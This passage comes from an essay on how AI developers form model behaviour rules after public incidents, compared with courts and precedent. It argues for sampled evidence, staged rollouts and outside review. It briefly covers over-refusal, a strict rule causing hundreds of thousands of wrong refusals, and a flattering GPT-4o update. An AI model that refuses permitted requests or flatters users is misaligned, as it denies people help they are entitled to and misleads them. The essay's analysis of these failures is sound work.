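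Counting versions also doesn't measure how common each situation is. Suppose a developer writes ten versions of an incident and a strict rule gives the right answer in eight. If those eight situations make up only 5 percent of the real conversations the rule will govern, and the other two make up 95 percent, the rule will be wrong 95 percent of the time. The developer would need to weight each version by its frequency in real use.

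Caputo, who has since begun working with the same research group, cites a later study, *Case Law Grounding*, by Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang. They found that both people and language models matched a group's own judgments more closely when they could consult past decisions than when they had only written guidelines. This is good evidence that precedents can communicate what a group wants. However, Chen and Zhang did not test whether the precedents resemble the cases a model will meet in use, so a model could accurately follow a biased collection.

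### How developers differ from courts

Some features of AI companies make distorted rules less likely than in court, and others make them more likely.

| Feature of AI developers | Likely effect on distortion |
|---|---|
| They can sample their own usage records | Reduces it, by showing where a rule works as well as where it fails |
| They have no dispute to decide | Reduces it, though the company may still want to show that it has responded |
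| They can change a rule without overturning precedent | Shortens the life of a mistake, but makes overreaction easier |
| They can apply a rule to every conversation at once | Increases the damage from a mistake, unless they test the rule on a small group first |
| They usually hear no opposing parties | Increases it, because nobody speaks for the users whom a new rule would burden |
| They seldom give full public reasons | Increases it, because outsiders can't easily find the mistake |
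| They usually face no independent review | Increases it, because the company judges its own response |

The ability to sample is the most valuable of these. Schauer thinks the main lesson of his argument is that rule-makers need systematic evidence about many events, which courts are badly placed to collect. For example, drivers who contest their tickets are too narrow a group to base a speed limit on. Schauer prefers rules from agencies and standing committees, which can study a subject without deciding a dispute. A developer can conduct such a study faster than most agencies, but its sample may have gaps because some users and businesses don't allow the company to keep or read their conversations.

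Speed is valuable mainly if the developer tests a rule before applying it everywhere. Suppose its models hold 100 million conversations a day, and a new rule causes a wrong refusal in one of every 1,000. Even if the developer fixes the rule within a week, the rule will cause 700,000 wrong refusals. If the developer had first tried the rule on a random 1 percent of conversations, it would have caused 7,000, and the developer could have compared those conversations with the other 99 percent. Courts can make a similar but slower comparison when states adopt different rules, as Colorado and Utah did for faulty buildings. The test has to measure the right thing, however, and OpenAI's test of its flattering GPT-4o update did not.

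Opposing lawyers give a judge some protection against a one-sided story, because each looks for the harm that the other's proposed rule would do. After a public incident, a developer hears from the people its model hurt, but rarely from the people whom a stricter rule would keep from getting help. The developer could assign someone to argue for this second group. The strip-search experiment by Wistrich and colleagues weakly supports this, since judges ruled for the sympathetic student less often when the suit reminded them of other arrestees.

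Published reasons can leave out what actually influenced the decision-maker, as they seem to have done in Spamann and Klöhn's war crimes experiment. A developer could also publish how many mistakes the old and new rules each made on the same random sample.

Independent review can catch a distorted rule soon after a court adopts it, as the larger group of judges did in *Garcia v. Google*. Those judges had no stake in the dispute, whereas the staff who review an AI company's rules work for the company the incident embarrassed. An outside board would help reduce this conflict of interest. But if it reviewed only famous incidents, it would see the same biased selection of cases as the company, so it would also need access to a random sample of conversations.
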